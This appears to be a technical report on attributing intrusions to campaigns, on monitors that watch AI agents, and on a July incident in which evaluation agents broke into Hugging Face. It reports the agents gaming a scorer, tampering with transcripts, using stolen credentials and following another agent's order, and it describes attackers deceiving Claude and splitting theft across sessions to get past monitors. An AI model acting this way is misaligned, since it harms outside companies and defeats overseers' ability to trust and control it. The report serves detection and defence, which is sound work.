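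A network connection can link the graphs of two machines. If both machines record the same addresses, ports and protocol at about the same time, their graphs share a node. This often works inside one company, although equipment that rewrites addresses can prevent the match. When the connection crosses a trust boundary, the investigator has only one side's records. In the eight-node example, the path ends at address B, and any later use of the token would appear in someone else's logs, with no edge leading back to the shell.

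Activity that passes through a public service is harder still to trace, because the two agents never connect to each other. In the Alder, Birch and Cedar case, one agent posted a note at Cedar and another read it. Birch's graph could show a process sending data to Cedar, and the other machine's graph could show a process receiving data from it. Treating Cedar as a single node would link these two processes, but it would also link every customer who posted something with every customer who later read anything. With a thousand of each, there could be up to a million dependencies, the same dependency explosion as with the worker, except that the shared node is now a whole company.

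The remedy is again to split the service into smaller units. If Cedar records each note as its own node, the path runs from the first agent's connection to note k9f2 and on to the second agent's connection. Cedar's records don't show which process made either connection, so tracing the full path requires records from all the parties. For the July message board, METR didn't need most of this because it had the agents' transcripts.

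## Linking events that share no recorded cause

When someone uses a stolen token at another company, no log records the link between the theft and the token's use. The investigator has to base any link on what the two events have in common, such as the token, the hosting company or the time of night, and judge how easily unrelated events could share those features.

### Which matches count for most

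A match between two events is strong evidence that they belong to the same campaign if such matches are common within a campaign and very rare between unrelated events. The table below starts with the kinds of match that are usually strongest.

| Shared feature | Usual strength | How unrelated events can come to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | Strong | Somebody published or sold it, or the rightful owner still uses it |
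| Staging account, where intruders store files | Strong | Several people have the password |
| Unique payload, such as a script containing a random value | Strong | Somebody copied it from a public site or a victim's machine |
| Infrastructure, such as an address, domain or hosting company | Medium | Many customers share it, or the provider reassigned it |
| Tool fingerprint, such as an unusual build of a software library | Medium | Both intruders downloaded the same tool |
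| Naming habit, such as a prefix on new accounts | Medium | The tool or the model chose the names |
| Timing | Weak | On a busy system, something else is always happening |
| Choice of target | Weak | Many intruders look for the same data or the same flaw |

The strength of the evidence varies widely within each row. A domain that only the attacker controls is much stronger evidence than a hosting company with a million customers, and a key that somebody posted on a public forum may be weaker than either.

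Unlike a shared hosting company, a stolen credential also helps establish the order of events, because somebody had to steal it before an intruder could use it. The same is true of any value that one step revealed and a later step used, such as a file path or the name of an internal server.

### From fixed rules to scores

Security monitoring has had this problem since the 1990s, when early intrusion detectors raised a separate alert for every suspicious packet or login. One attack could produce thousands of alerts, so researchers began looking for ways to combine them, a task they called alert correlation.

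In 2001 Alfonso Valdes and Keith Skinner of SRI International proposed scoring pairs of alerts by similarity. Their method compared addresses, ports, times and types of attack, and weighted each comparison according to how much similarity to expect. A year later Peng Ning, Yun Cui and Douglas Reeves proposed linking alerts when one step of an attack prepares for another. For each type of alert, an expert wrote down what an attacker needs beforehand and what the attacker gains. If a scan reveals a database server and a later attack requires knowledge of that server, the method links the two alerts. However, someone has to describe every type of attack in advance, and the method can't connect the steps before and after one that raises no alert.

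Most commercial monitoring products use simpler rules, which link events that share an address or account within a fixed period. A current example is Elastic's *AWS Credentials Used from GitHub Actions and Non-CI/CD Infrastructure*. GitHub Actions is a service that builds and tests code automatically, and companies often give it credentials for their Amazon cloud accounts. Every hour, the rule searches the past seven days and raises an alert if the same credential was used from both GitHub Actions and other machines.

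This rule is sensible because it relies on the kind of match at the top of the table, but it can still fail. If a project builds its code once a month and a thief uses the key ten days after the last build, the two uses never fall within the same seven-day search, so the rule misses the theft. If an engineer uses the key from a laptop to fix a failed build, the rule raises a false alarm. A rule either matches or doesn't, so it can't take into account that the laptop belongs to a colleague, or that the unfamiliar machine also contacted a server known from another break-in.

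Linking events by IP address fails when an intruder's tools send each request through a different proxy. Matching on hosting company instead would link the intruder's requests, but it would also include those of thousands of innocent customers.

### Weighing evidence with odds

Statisticians had already solved a similar problem. In *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter of Canada's national statistics bureau asked how to decide whether two records describe the same person when they have no identity number in common. For each field, such as surname or year of birth, they used two probabilities:

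- m is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong together.
- u is the probability that it agrees when they don't.

Agreement multiplies the odds that the records belong together by m/u, and disagreement multiplies them by (1 − m)/(1 − u). Writing R for whichever ratio applies to each field, the calculation is

final odds = prior odds × R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

Suppose an investigator is comparing two clusters of events from different companies. Before looking at the details, the investigator puts the odds that both belong to the same campaign at 1 to 10,000, a figure used here only for illustration.

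| Field | m | u | Ratio if it agrees | Ratio if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare stolen credential | 0.3 | 0.00001 | 30,000 | 0.7 |
| Hosting company | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Close timing | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.56 |

If all three agree, the evidence multiplies the odds by 30,000 × 3 × 5 = 450,000. The final odds are 450,000 to 10,000, or 45 to 1, which is a probability of about 98%.

If the clusters contain different credentials, the multiplier is only 0.7 × 3 × 5 = 10.5, and the probability is about 0.1%. In this example, two break-ins from the same hosting company on the same night are almost certainly unconnected, even though they might look connected side by side in the logs.

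A missing field should not count as a disagreement. If one company didn't log credentials, the investigator leaves that field out, and the probability is about 0.15%. The difference is small here because m is low, meaning parts of one campaign often use different credentials. For a field that nearly always agrees within a campaign, treating a blank as a disagreement could rule out a real link.

Fellegi and Sunter used two thresholds. Pairs that score above the upper one count as links, pairs that score below the lower one don't, and a person reviews the rest. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen error rates, this method leaves as few pairs as possible to review. A security team may want different upper thresholds for different decisions. A 90% chance of a link is enough to justify replacing a password, but probably not enough to justify telling customers that somebody stole their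 data.

The hard part is finding realistic values for m and u. An investigator can estimate u by checking how often unrelated clusters share a value, but estimating m requires correctly reconstructed campaigns, and few exist for AI agents.

The result can also be very sensitive to u. The credential in the example was rare and secret. If it had instead leaked onto a public website, and unrelated clusters shared it 1% of the time, the ratio would fall from 30,000 to 30 and the probability from 98% to about 4%. Strangers do try leaked keys. *Beyond valid credentials* (McCloskey, 2026) describes scripts that test lists of Amazon keys to find which ones give access to Amazon's hosted AI models. Two people with the same list would leave the same key in the logs. For a similar reason, the credential match between OpenAI and Hugging Face on 20 July needed other supporting evidence.

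### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the fields are independent among linked pairs and among unrelated pairs, but in attack data the fields are often dependent.

Suppose two clusters have four features in common: a prefix on account names, a style of section header, the name the software sends when it connects, and the order of the first few commands. If each feature has a likelihood ratio of 20 and the four are independent, their combined ratio is 160,000. With prior odds of 1 to 10,000 that the clusters are linked, the odds become 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. But if all four features come from the same public hacking tool, any one of them predicts the other three. The combined ratio is then only 20, and the probability of a link is 0.2%.

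For two fields A and B, the correct combined ratio is

R = (m_A / u_A) × (m_B|A / u_B|A)

where m_B|A and u_B|A are the probabilities that B agrees given that A already does. If B always accompanies A, both equal 1 and B adds nothing. Investigators rarely have enough data to estimate these figures, so a rougher approach is to sort the features by where they come from and count only the strongest one from each origin.

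The prior odds can cause double counting too. An investigator who compares two clusters because they occurred on the same night has already used the timing to choose them. The prior odds for such a pair should be higher than for a random pair, but the investigator can't then multiply them by five for the same timing.

### How false links chain together

Suppose an investigator has 10,000 clusters, each containing a few events that clearly belong together. The clusters form about 50 million pairs. If 100 of the clusters belong to one campaign, they form 4,950 of those pairs, or about 1 in 10,000, which is one way to arrive at the prior odds used above.

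Even an error rate of 1 in 100,000, the value of u for the rare credential, produces about 500 false links over 50 million pairs. A rule that joined clusters by that credential alone would find about 1,500 of the campaign's 4,950 true links along with those 500 false ones. About ten of the false links would attach an unrelated cluster to the campaign. If those clusters came from ten different companies, the investigator would report as victims ten companies that the campaign had not attacked.

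Also requiring the hosting company and timing to match leaves only about 10 false links and 450 true ones. As few as 99 well-placed links could connect all 100 clusters, but in practice links tend to be concentrated within groups of clusters. For example, the clusters from a break-in may have dozens of links to one another but only one, through a stolen key, to the clusters from the theft that followed.

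The simplest way to turn links into campaigns is to group everything that connects, directly or indirectly. If A matches B because of an address, and B matches C because of a file, A and C end up in the same campaign even though they have nothing in common. With 500 false links scattered at random, the damage is mostly limited to pairs and small groups. It grows abruptly once the average cluster has more than one false link. Random network theory predicts that an error rate of 2 in 10,000 would join about 80% of the clusters into one false campaign.

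In practice, false links aren't scattered at random, so the collapse can come sooner. If 300 unrelated clusters used one popular proxy address, a rule that links clusters sharing an address would create 44,850 false links.

A stricter method adds a cluster to a group only if it matches every cluster already there. This prevents chaining, but it would also break up most real campaigns, because their first and last stages often have nothing in common. A workable compromise is to ignore values that too many clusters share, then have a person review any link whose removal would split a group in two. Each of these links should be stored with its probability and the evidence for it, so that someone can undo the merger later.

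### What joined the campaigns of 2026

Stolen credentials link the stages of an intrusion that the cloud security company Sysdig recorded on 10 May. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) traces the intrusion through an exposed data analysis server, an Amazon cloud account, and a login server that led to an internal database. The intruder began collecting credentials on the first server at 18:24 and took two Amazon keys. At 19:26 somebody used one of those keys to call Amazon's API, and soon afterward retrieved a login key for the login server.

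The intruder's IP addresses were of little use for linking the events. The intruder reached the first server from an address in Indonesia and made the later calls through Cloudflare's Workers service. Twelve requests for stored secrets came from 11 addresses in 22 seconds, so a rule that required three requests from one address would have missed them all. Grouping the same requests by Amazon key would produce at most two groups, because the intruder had taken only two keys. On the login server, eight sessions from six addresses all used the same login key.

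Timing would have helped even less. In the report's timetable, about 62 minutes passed between the theft of the Amazon keys and their first use. Clark gives this gap as four minutes, but that is the time between the first use and the first login with the stolen login key. A rule that joined only events within half an hour of each other would have separated the break-in from everything that followed.

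The keys show that information passed from one stage to the next. One intruder could have sold them to another during that hour. That seems unlikely, but neither the credential match nor the style of the commands can rule it out. Clark uses that style to argue that an AI agent was composing the commands as it went.

One intruder in Amazon's cloud can look like many by using several identities. In a November 2025 case from Sysdig, the attackers moved through 19 identities, according to Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026). Elastic Security Labs' *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* describes an intrusion that involved eight identities in four accounts over 16 days. That intrusion used CyberStrikeAI, a framework built for authorized security testing.

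Fifty-six calls in 141 milliseconds is one every 2.5 milliseconds. On a quiet account, that rate is strong evidence that one program made all of them, but it can't connect them to an identity that appears ten days later. CloudTrail, the source of the record in this case, may provide that connection. When one identity creates a key for another, or takes on a role in a second account, the log entry can include both identities, which makes the link a recorded cause. If the intruder instead finds the second key in a file, CloudTrail has no such entry, and the investigator has to match the theft with the later use. A seven-day search would also miss more than half of a 16-day intrusion.

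Infrastructure provided the link in another CyberStrikeAI case, an attack on an internet service provider that Microsoft investigated. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that the hacked machines had contacted an address whose web page was a CyberStrikeAI console. This is stronger evidence than most address matches because Microsoft judged that the attacker controlled the console. Microsoft cautions that the link doesn't show how the attacker carried out each action or which actions the AI chose.

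The attacker's reuse of information connected the machines within the network. According to The Hacker News, the attacker read the first server's settings, tested the web addresses in them, and found one that accepted uploads. The attacker then used the same route to plant files on several other servers. Someone without access to the first server's settings would have been much less likely to choose that route.

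The same infrastructure later ran a modified version of ARTEX, another attack framework, under the name Hounded. Grouping attacks by framework would have attributed this operator's attacks to two different operators. It could also have grouped them with attacks by unrelated people, because CyberStrikeAI was open source until November. *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers its use in another campaign, but the shared tool is little reason to think that the same people were responsible.

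Investigators had the attackers' own records in several of Unit 42's cases. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes attackers who used a framework named Cairn, which logged its own activity. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) reports that the researchers documented 25 operations against at least 19 organizations. The researchers judged that one operator or a small group was probably behind the campaign, but they couldn't match every operation to a target. Attacker logs can show that an operation took place without showing which victim's records belong with it.

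EconoTimes reports that Unit 42 had moderate confidence in a connection to Chinese intelligence collection, citing instructions in Chinese, Chinese AI models and the choice of targets. Unit 42 did not conclude that the Chinese government was involved. Counting the language and the models as independent evidence would overstate the case, because people who write instructions in Chinese are probably more likely to choose a Chinese model.

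In the July campaign that came to light when an agent published its working directory, Unit 42 identified an actor who used the names knaithe and KnYuan and gave the agent orders through Telegram. An alias in the operator's own files is better evidence than an account name that an agent chose on a victim's machine, because the model may have made it up.

In the ransomware case, some of the evidence came from the attacker, who told Unit 42 during negotiations that the attack had used advanced AI models and specialized agent frameworks. The attacker had also directed an agent to leave behind an 80-page report on the weaknesses it had exploited. An investigator can check the company's logs for each action listed in such a report. The attacker was demanding money and had reason to exaggerate, so the report isn't proof by itself. The logs also contain a chain of credentials. Tokens from source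 code opened the company's store of secrets, and keys stolen later gave access to its cloud AI services.

### When unrelated attackers look alike

Two attackers who use the same framework start with the same instructions, tools and default names. One such framework, ARTEX, is open source and has hundreds of modified versions. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) warns against treating ARTEX activity as one campaign, because it comes from several unrelated operators. Wiz, the cloud security company where McCarthy and Ramati work, found labels such as "pentest" on accounts and machines in these attacks, but two attacks with the same label may be unrelated.

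Some traits come from the model itself, such as the section headers in every campaign that Dekel and Fakterman tracked. If nearly all attacking agents use these headers, then u is close to 1 and so is the ratio. Because m can't be more than 1, a match can multiply the odds by at most 1/u. If half of all attackers used the same framework, finding it in two attacks could at most double the odds that they were connected, for example from 1:10,000 to 2:10,000.

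Attackers with the same task may also take the same steps without sharing any software. McCloskey found two unrelated scripts that both worked through lists of Amazon keys, looked up whose keys they were, tried Amazon's AI service in several regions, and saved the ones that worked. There are few other sensible ways to do that job. The agents at Hugging Face and the intruder in the Sysdig case also asked Amazon whose credentials they had. Small choices that don't matter to the task are better evidence of a link. For example, Amazon offers two different calls for sending a request to a model, and McCloskey noticed that newer tooling used one where earlier platforms had used the other.

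Style can also make one attacker look like several. The Cairn operators used three different models, according to EconoTimes. The actor behind the July campaign relied mainly on the Chinese model DeepSeek, but IT Brew reports that the actor also used Claude Code and that there were signs of two other coding agents. In one campaign Faisal describes, an agent planted files in more than 40 places on a Windows server, rotating between five versions. Grouping the files by exact match would have split one agent's work into five groups. Clark expects the problem to get worse because agents tailor their commands to each target, leaving a different fingerprint every time.

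To tell two users of the same framework apart, investigators need something specific to one installation. McCarthy and Ramati found such evidence in a campaign they named ARTEX-Harvester, which they tied, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organizations between late October and mid-November 2026. Nearly every request came from a different address, and one target alone received requests from more than 220 addresses. The researchers connected the activity through an unusual build of boto3 (Amazon's software library for Python), overlap in the pools of proxies, and a task number that kept rising from one victim to the next.

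Task numbers can help show whether activity at two victims came from the same installation. Suppose one victim finds tasks 4101, 4104 and 4109 in its logs, another finds 4102 and 4107, and sorting all five by time also puts them in numerical order. If two separate installations used numbers in the same range, and every way of interleaving the two lists were equally likely, the orders would agree by chance 1 time in 10. With ten tasks at each victim, the chance falls to 1 in 184,756. If the same number appeared at both victims days apart, that would suggest two installations or a counter that somebody had reset.

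## Deciding whether linked actions serve one goal

Shared keys, proxies and task numbers can show that events came from one operation without revealing its purpose. Investigators need to know the purpose to infer what else the intruder probably looked for. Monitors, the programs that watch agents as they run, need this information to tell an attack from ordinary work before any damage is done.

### Steps that look harmless one at a time

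Suppose someone makes five requests to a company's maintenance agent, each in a new session. The agent lists the company's data sources, describes the settings files, reads one of those files to help fix a failed connection, summarizes it for internal documentation, and sends the summary to an outside monitoring service. Engineers often make requests like these. But if the file contained a database password, the five steps together have sent it outside the company. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) uses a similar sequence to explain why a filter that checks one message or session at a time can allow every step of a theft.

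Azarafrooz argues that this is mainly how attackers got past Claude's safeguards in the espionage campaign of September 2025. In its own account, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic calls the attackers GTG-1002. *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, says the attackers convinced Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a cybersecurity firm. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that Claude Code did 80 to 90% of the work, from scouting the targets to gathering data for removal.

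The cover story made each step easier to accept, because security firms do scan networks and test passwords. It is much less plausible for the whole campaign, which targeted about 30 organizations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. Few firms would be testing all of those at once and collecting their data.

*Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*, published by The National CIO Review, reports that Anthropic banned the accounts involved. The campaign used more than one account, so watching any single account could not have revealed all of it. A label such as GTG-1002 is therefore a judgment that certain accounts and sessions belong together. One public index lists 37 such labels for Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report alone.

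Checks on single actions still catch many dangerous ones when nobody has tried to make each step look innocent. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI tested its auto-review tool, a second model that checks certain commands before an agent may run them, on runs from the July incident. The tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. The July agents often took steps that looked bad in isolation, such as using stolen credentials on another company's servers.

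### Judging the whole trajectory

A trajectory-level monitor judges an agent's actions as a sequence:

1. It records each new action, with the request behind it and the result.
2. It decides which earlier records to keep for comparison.
3. It updates its estimate of whether the sequence as a whole serves a harmful goal.
4. It combines the estimates for sessions and accounts that seem to belong together, and raises an alert if the result passes a threshold.

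The update can use odds in the same way as record linkage. For the nth action aₙ,

new odds = old odds × P(aₙ | earlier actions, attack) / P(aₙ | earlier actions, ordinary work)

Suppose one sequence in 100,000 is an attack, and each of the five requests to the maintenance agent is three times as common in attacks as in ordinary work. A monitor that scored each request separately would multiply the odds of an attack by 3⁵ = 243, which raises the probability to only about 0.2%. But sending a summary to an outside address is far more suspicious when the summary comes from a file with a password in it. If that makes the last step 3,000 times as common in attacks, the odds are multiplied by 3⁴ × 3,000 = 243,000 and the probability rises to about 71%. Nearly all the evidence comes from the connection between the steps, and a monitor that no longer has a record of the file can't use it.

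A language model acting as a monitor doesn't calculate these ratios, but it needs the same information. It could keep every message, though language models get worse at using long histories. Azarafrooz proposes ranking fragments from all sessions and keeping only the 50 most suspicious in memory. But an early step may look too ordinary to keep. A request for a list of data sources, for example, would probably rank low when it arrived, and once the monitor had dropped it, the monitor couldn't recover it when a later step made it relevant.

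Combining sessions can make harmless activity look like an attack. Suppose a certain kind of theft has three steps, and each appears independently in 1% of harmless sessions. All three would appear in the same harmless session about once in a million. In a pool of 100 harmless sessions from one user, each step has a 63% chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), so all three appear in about 25% of such pools. A monitor that only checks whether the steps are present would therefore flag about a quarter of these users. It should also check whether one step used what another produced, for instance whether the text sent out came from the file that an earlier session read. Wrongly linking two accounts can also cause false alarms, because the monitor may combine one user's file access with another's outgoing message.

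### A test with attacks spread over many sessions

Azarafrooz built CSTM-Bench, a benchmark, to compare these designs. Each of its 54 scenarios consists of conversations with one of seven kinds of company agent, such as a customer support agent or a code reviewer. Each agent has a written policy that defines violations. In 26 scenarios, an attack is spread over several sessions and surrounded by ordinary work. Another 14 contain only ordinary work, and the last 14 contain harmless work that resembles an attack, such as a long series of routine approvals followed by one more request to approve something. The benchmark has about 1,200 messages in 1,100 sessions, and only 109 of the messages belong to attacks.

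The benchmark compares three monitors. One judges each session separately, one reads the full log in a single pass, and one uses the 50-fragment memory. The data has two versions. In the second, a language model reworded the attack sessions that the session-by-session monitor had flagged, while keeping details such as file paths and web addresses.

In the first version, the session-by-session monitor flagged all 26 attacks, so they could be detected without viewing sessions together. The full-log monitor missed some of them even though it had read everything. The longest scenario was about 133,000 tokens, well within the model's limit of a million. The monitor seems to have overlooked the attack messages among the ordinary ones.

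In the second version, both monitors' recall, the share of attacks they caught, fell by roughly half. The session-by-session monitor was almost certain to do worse, since the rewording was designed to get past it. The full-log monitor's drop is more informative because the rewording didn't target that monitor. The paper is inconsistent about how many attacks became undetectable from any single session. It gives the number as 12, but also reports that the rewording cleared every flagged session in 14 attacks.

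Azarafrooz reports that only the monitor with the 50-fragment memory kept its recall in both versions, and that it did best overall in each. The session-by-session monitor flagged every attack in the first version, so any advantage over it there must come from something else, such as fewer false alarms or earlier warnings. The results come from one family of models, Anthropic's Claude, with first-draft prompts, and Azarafrooz warns against treating them as estimates of performance on real traffic.

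The benchmark also takes account of running costs. A language model can reuse earlier computation if the beginning of its input hasn't changed. If a new fragment enters a 50-item memory at position 41, the first 40 items are unchanged and the stability score is 40/50 = 0.8. If it enters at the top, the score is 0 and the model has to process everything again. The overall score is

CSTM = 0.7 × F₁ + 0.3 × stability

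where F₁ combines the share of attacks caught before they do harm with a measure of how few false alarms there are. This formula can reward the wrong monitor. One with an F₁ of 0.8 and stability of 0.2 scores 0.62, while a less accurate one with 0.6 and 0.8 scores 0.66. A security team would do better to compare detection and cost separately.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose that ten sessions in a million are malicious, and a monitor catches 99% of those while flagging only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would raise 9.9 correct alerts on average and about 1,000 false ones. The share of alerts that are real is

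(10 × 0.99) / (10 × 0.99 + 999,990 × 0.001) ≈ 9.9 / 1,010 ≈ 1%

Catching every malicious session would barely increase the share of alerts that are real. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor would have to flag only about one in 100,000 harmless sessions.

CSTM-Bench defines "precision" as 1 minus the false-alarm rate, which hides this problem. By that definition, the monitor in the example has a precision of 99.9%, although 99% of its alerts are wrong. The benchmark also has too few harmless scenarios to confirm a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1%. A monitor that raised no false alarms in all 28 of them could still plausibly have a rate of up to 10%. Being reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless scenarios without a false alarm.

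Combining sessions by account can greatly increase the share of reports that are correct. Suppose the million sessions come from 100,000 accounts with ten sessions each, and all ten malicious sessions belong to one account. If the monitor reports only accounts with at least two flagged sessions, it will almost certainly report the attacker, along with about 4.5 innocent accounts. About 18% of its reports would then be correct, up from 1%. This assumes that false alarms fall at random, but a security researcher's account might set off the monitor every day.

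The share of real alerts also depends on where the monitor runs, so a monitor that is almost useless across all of a company's traffic can work well on one risky set of runs. In July, OpenAI ran at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and about 1,200 of them used the message board. If the total was 50,000, the same monitor would have raised about 1,188 correct alerts and 49 false ones, so 96% would have been real.

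### OpenAI's claim of a day's warning

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it didn't run them on the July evaluations. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitoring it had by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. If the breach is dated to 04:38 on 11 July, when a Hugging Face server first exposed its settings, the alert would have come before the agents found the 14 Hugging Face credentials. Stopping the runs then would probably have prevented the intrusion.

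The claim comes from a retrospective test, in which OpenAI knew what had happened and what to look for. During its review, OpenAI used that knowledge to make its monitors better at catching the kinds of behavior involved. The result is good evidence that the July transcripts contained clear warning signs, but much weaker evidence that the same monitor would catch a different campaign. A fairer test would fix the monitor in advance, run it on new activity, and count false alarms as well as catches.

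Responders also have to act on a page. OpenAI now expects them to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false positive. But on 27 June, responders correctly traced the alert to ExploitGym, found the message board, and saw no need to stop the run. A deadline helps when responders don't understand the activity, but these responders knew what the agents were doing and misjudged how much it mattered.

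### What can reveal a goal

Azarafrooz argues that the best place to look for an attacker's goal is in the prompts, before the agent has done anything. The argument treats an attack as a chain in which the goal G leads to the prompt P, which leads to the agent's actions E, which leave the logs L. A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

I(G; P) ≥ I(G; E) ≥ I(G; L)

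where I(X; Y) is the amount of information that Y carries about X. In such a chain, logs can't contain more information about the goal than the prompt did.

This makes sense when a person gives an agent a harmful goal. It doesn't fit the July campaign, in which no person wanted to attack Hugging Face. The prompts asked the agents to solve ExploitGym tasks using only a specified weakness in each target program. The goal of getting into Hugging Face arose later, so investigators had to look for it in the agents' actions, messages to one another and written reasoning.

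An action helps distinguish between two possible goals only if it is more likely under one than the other. On 12 July, agents downloaded a 731-megabyte private file related to CyberGym. An agent looking for solutions might well have done this, and so might one trying to learn how such tests are scored. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8, the download would multiply the odds in favor of the first goal by only about 1.1. Stronger evidence is that some agents searched Hugging Face's network for a connection to the machines running their own target programs. That would be an odd way to look for answers, but it makes sense for an agent trying to replace its target with an easier one.

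The results of an action can be misleading too, because agents act on what they believe. In ExploitGym, an agent proves it has broken into a program by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. Within hours of starting the main message board, agents had worked out how to compute the correct flag for any task. According to METR, they could have submitted it and received full marks. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check. An investigator who knew only how the real scorer worked might conclude that the agents had everything they needed by 9 July and must have attacked Hugging Face for some other reason.

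Messages between agents help because they contain requests and instructions that a victim's logs don't. Messages meant for outsiders deserve less trust. One agent proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described it as temporary network diagnostics. Even an honest message between agents doesn't show whether the recipient obeyed it. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Only the hesitant agent's reasoning shows that this message changed its mind.

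Written reasoning is the most direct evidence of motive, although a model can leave out what influenced it. There is some reason to trust the reasoning in the July case. The agents worked hard to alter the record of their actions, but METR found no sign that they tried to manipulate their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. Investigators may not be able to rely on written reasoning for long, because future models may put less of their reasoning into words.

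### Looking for answers or studying the scorer

OpenAI and METR both concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on ExploitGym, but they emphasize different ways of cheating. In its first announcement, OpenAI said the models had inferred that Hugging Face might host ExploitGym solutions. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) accordingly described a plot to steal the test's answers. OpenAI's August technical report again described agents looking for solutions online. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

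METR's main evidence is an analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack between about 08:00 and 09:00 on 11 July, the hour when the most agents joined. An AI model read their transcripts and tagged every motive it found.

| Motive found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its code or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
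| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The tags add up to 367, or nearly four per agent. At least 86 agents must have had both of the top two tags (97 + 89 − 100), so the two accounts differ less than they seem to. When the model had to choose one primary motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%.

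These figures are fairly rough. METR had no time to check the tags carefully and thinks the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. For example, an agent looking for records of earlier attempts might have wanted to copy a solution or to see how the scorer had responded. Agents that joined at quieter times may have had different reasons.

METR's account still fits the rest of the evidence better. The agents already had the flags, and many were convinced that their tasks were impossible, which would mean there was no legitimate solution to steal. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI's blog post on the incident also supports METR on this point. It reports that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag because of what they believed about the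 scorer.

OpenAI's account may be closer to how the search began. On the morning of 9 July, the agent that had started the main message board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face containing another model's attempts at CyberGym. It thought the attempts might be useful and asked whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. Two days later, hundreds of agents were inside or trying to get in, and some only vaguely hoped to find something that would help the group.

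If the agents wanted answers, the obvious places to check are sites that might store them. If they wanted to understand and trick the scorer, investigators should also check OpenAI's own evaluation systems, where agents were trying to swap the programs they had to attack. Securing the answers better would do little to stop an agent that is trying to fool the scorer.

### Sorting the messages by purpose

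To see what the agents were working on as a group, METR sorted their messages into workstreams, or lines of work with a common purpose. An AI model first went through each transcript in sections, picking out up to five of the most important messages the agent had written and ten that it had read. It summarized each one using the surrounding text, because many messages made little sense on their own. METR then matched the writers with the readers.

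Another AI agent drew up a list of 56 detailed categories, and a third model assigned each message to one of them. METR combined these into broader groups that matched the agents' main aims, such as replacing the target programs, tricking the scorer and attacking Hugging Face. It also put transcript tampering in the scorer group, because the model couldn't reliably tell the two apart. This does little harm when deciding whether the agents had a common aim, since they tampered with transcripts to fool the scorer, but it would seriously hinder anyone trying to measure how much effort went into concealment.

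By 10 July, most messages were about how to make a cheat look legitimate. By the following afternoon, about 60% of the messages and files were about Hugging Face. Among messages rated very important, the figure was about 90%. METR also produced charts that weight each reading of a message by the square of the message's importance rating, so reading a message rated 5 counts 25 times as much as reading one rated 1. This weighting helps show what changed the agents' behavior, but it makes the result depend heavily on an AI model's ratings.

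### Seven hundred tasks and one campaign

Each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had its own ExploitGym task, and having the same kind of goal doesn't make a group. If 700 students each cheat on their own exam, there are 700 separate cases of cheating. Three criteria can help decide whether many agents formed one campaign:

- **Shared objective:** they worked toward a result that would serve the group, such as a cheat that worked on every task.
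- **Assignments:** some agents gave out work, and others did it.
- **Shared resources:** they used the same credentials, tools, machines or storage.

A shared objective defines a campaign. Assignments and shared resources are evidence of a shared objective, but either can exist without one.

The July agents meet all three criteria. The best evidence of a shared objective is that some agents risked or ended their own runs to learn something for the others. Several set up programs to report how the scorer behaved after they had submitted their work, when they could no longer benefit. One agent with a large remaining budget agreed to end its run early, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The decision wasn't purely generous, since the agent thought it had already spoiled its own chances, but its private goal alone wouldn't explain it.

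There is also good evidence that agents assigned work to other agents. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. METR randomly chose 30 agents and traced the work of 9 back to this agent, which had assigned it directly or through others. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. The agents also shared stolen credentials, the container on Modal, and the storage account at Organization 1.

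The group was disorderly, and agents got in one another's way. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent was blocking a queue and ignoring requests to pause. The campaign also continued without its leaders. METR identified the eleven most important coordinators of the Hugging Face attack, and all of them had stopped running by early on 12 July. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents were still downloading Hugging Face's source code the next day.

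Applying the criteria to other activity shows where the campaign ends.

| Activity | Shared objective | Assignments | Shared resources | Part of the same campaign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent searches Hugging Face for a missing file with an exposed credential, 13 May | No, it wanted a file for a training task | None known | Only the website and a public credential | No |
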